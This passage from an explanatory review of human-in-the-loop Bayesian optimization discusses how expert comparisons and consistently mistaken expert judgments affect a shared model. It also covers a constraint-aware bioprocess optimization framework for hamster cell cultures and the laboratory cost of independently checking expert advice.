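If an experiment costs 5 units and would raise the highest estimate by 0.08 on average, its gain is 0.016 per unit of cost. A comparison that costs 1 unit and would raise the estimate by 0.02 is the better choice because it gains more per unit, although it provides less information.

In simulations on a six-dimensional test function with these costs, the software spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter. Comparisons took 3% of the whole budget when the two actions cost the same, and 41% when an experiment cost 20 times as much as a comparison. When comparisons were much noisier, their share of the first quarter fell from 95% to 31%. The combined method usually did at least as well as methods that used only one source, and it consistently beat CoExBO.

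These simulated experts compared designs by their true values and made only random errors. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may have a mistaken idea of f, and that their model treats the resulting errors as noise. As a result, the model counts a consistent mistake as strong evidence.

Suppose design A is better than B by 0.2, but the expert wrongly believes the opposite. The model starts with equal probabilities for these two possibilities and assumes that the random error in each judgment and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under these assumptions, the expert would answer wrongly only 8% of the time. The table shows the model's probability that A is better after the expert chooses B, if every measurement is exactly right.

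| Measurements of each design | Expert asked once | Expert asked three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Less than 0.1% |
| One | 82% | 3% |
| Two | Over 99% | 65% |

The expert's three answers all come from the same mistaken belief, but the model treats them as independent, so it needs more measurements to recover. Representing that belief as its own function, separate from f, would let the model treat repeated answers as largely the same evidence. The model could also use designs that have both a judgment and a measurement to learn where the expert is unreliable. Haltia and colleagues leave this kind of model to future work.

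The problem also arises in multi-fidelity optimization, which combines rough sources of information that need few resources with accurate ones that need more. A rough simulation with a systematic error can mislead a search just as an expert can. In discussing research on using expert knowledge, Haltia and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mikkola, Martinelli and others on multi-fidelity optimization with unreliable sources.

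A wrong judgment does more direct damage in a shared model than in the other methods, because it can change the final recommendation even if no further experiment takes place. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the expert's answers influence which experiments the software runs but never enter its estimate of f.

### Choosing conditions for a cell culture

*A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) applies expert selection to a simulated culture of hamster cells that produce a medicine. Each recipe has eight settings, including temperature, acidity and the sugar in each feed. The aim is to produce as much of the medicine as possible with a purity above 80%.

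The software shows the expert a set of recipes that make different trade-offs between predicted yield, uncertainty, the probability of sufficient purity, and yield after small errors in the settings. No recipe in the set is worse than another on all four measures. The expert sets minimum requirements and picks several recipes to test. If the required purity is 80%, for example, a recipe with a predicted purity of 82% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points has a Φ(0.4), or 66%, probability of exceeding it.

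In the demonstration, the expert first required a 60% probability of sufficient purity and chose the five most uncertain recipes that qualified. After six rounds, the expert raised the requirement to 90% and excluded recipes about which there was little left to learn. Only three recipes remained, so the next round used three reactors instead of five. The recipe in the example above would have qualified in the first round but not in this later one.

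Stricker and colleagues also simulated four ways of choosing recipes, each with five random starts and 30 rounds. Always picking the recipe with the highest true yield worked best, followed by picking the highest predicted yield. Picking the most uncertain recipe or the one with the lowest true yield worked poorly. But even after 30 rounds of the worst possible choices, the model had identified untested recipes with high yields. It could still learn because the measurements were correct. With false reports, by contrast, a search may query a good point but end with a model that recommends a bad one.

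No real experts took part in this comparison, and the method has no guarantee like that of Xu and colleagues. Stricker and colleagues say the method is meant to let experts see the trade-offs and apply requirements that are hard to write into a formula, not to outperform Bayesian optimization. They acknowledge that the results depend on the expert's skill and consistency.

### What an independent check costs

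A laboratory can correct an expert's bad advice only as fast as it can take measurements. A perovskite aging test took nearly five days, though it could test 28 films at once. Making and testing a prototype battery cell takes at least a week. The simulated cell culture represents two weeks of growth, so thirty rounds of real cultures would take more than a year. A guarantee that bad advice does no harm in the long run is less useful to a laboratory that can run only ten rounds, and each piece of bad advice it follows may waste a week or more.

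Taste and comfort may have no independent measurement. An instrument can measure the sugar in a cookie or the muscle activity of someone wearing an exoskeleton, but neither reading shows whether the person likes the result. A method like that of Xu and colleagues could still help if the adviser and the judge were different people. For example, a baker could accept or reject proposed recipes while a separate panel scored the cookies. The panel's scores would limit the damage from the baker's mistakes, but the method would not correct a mistake that the whole panel shared.
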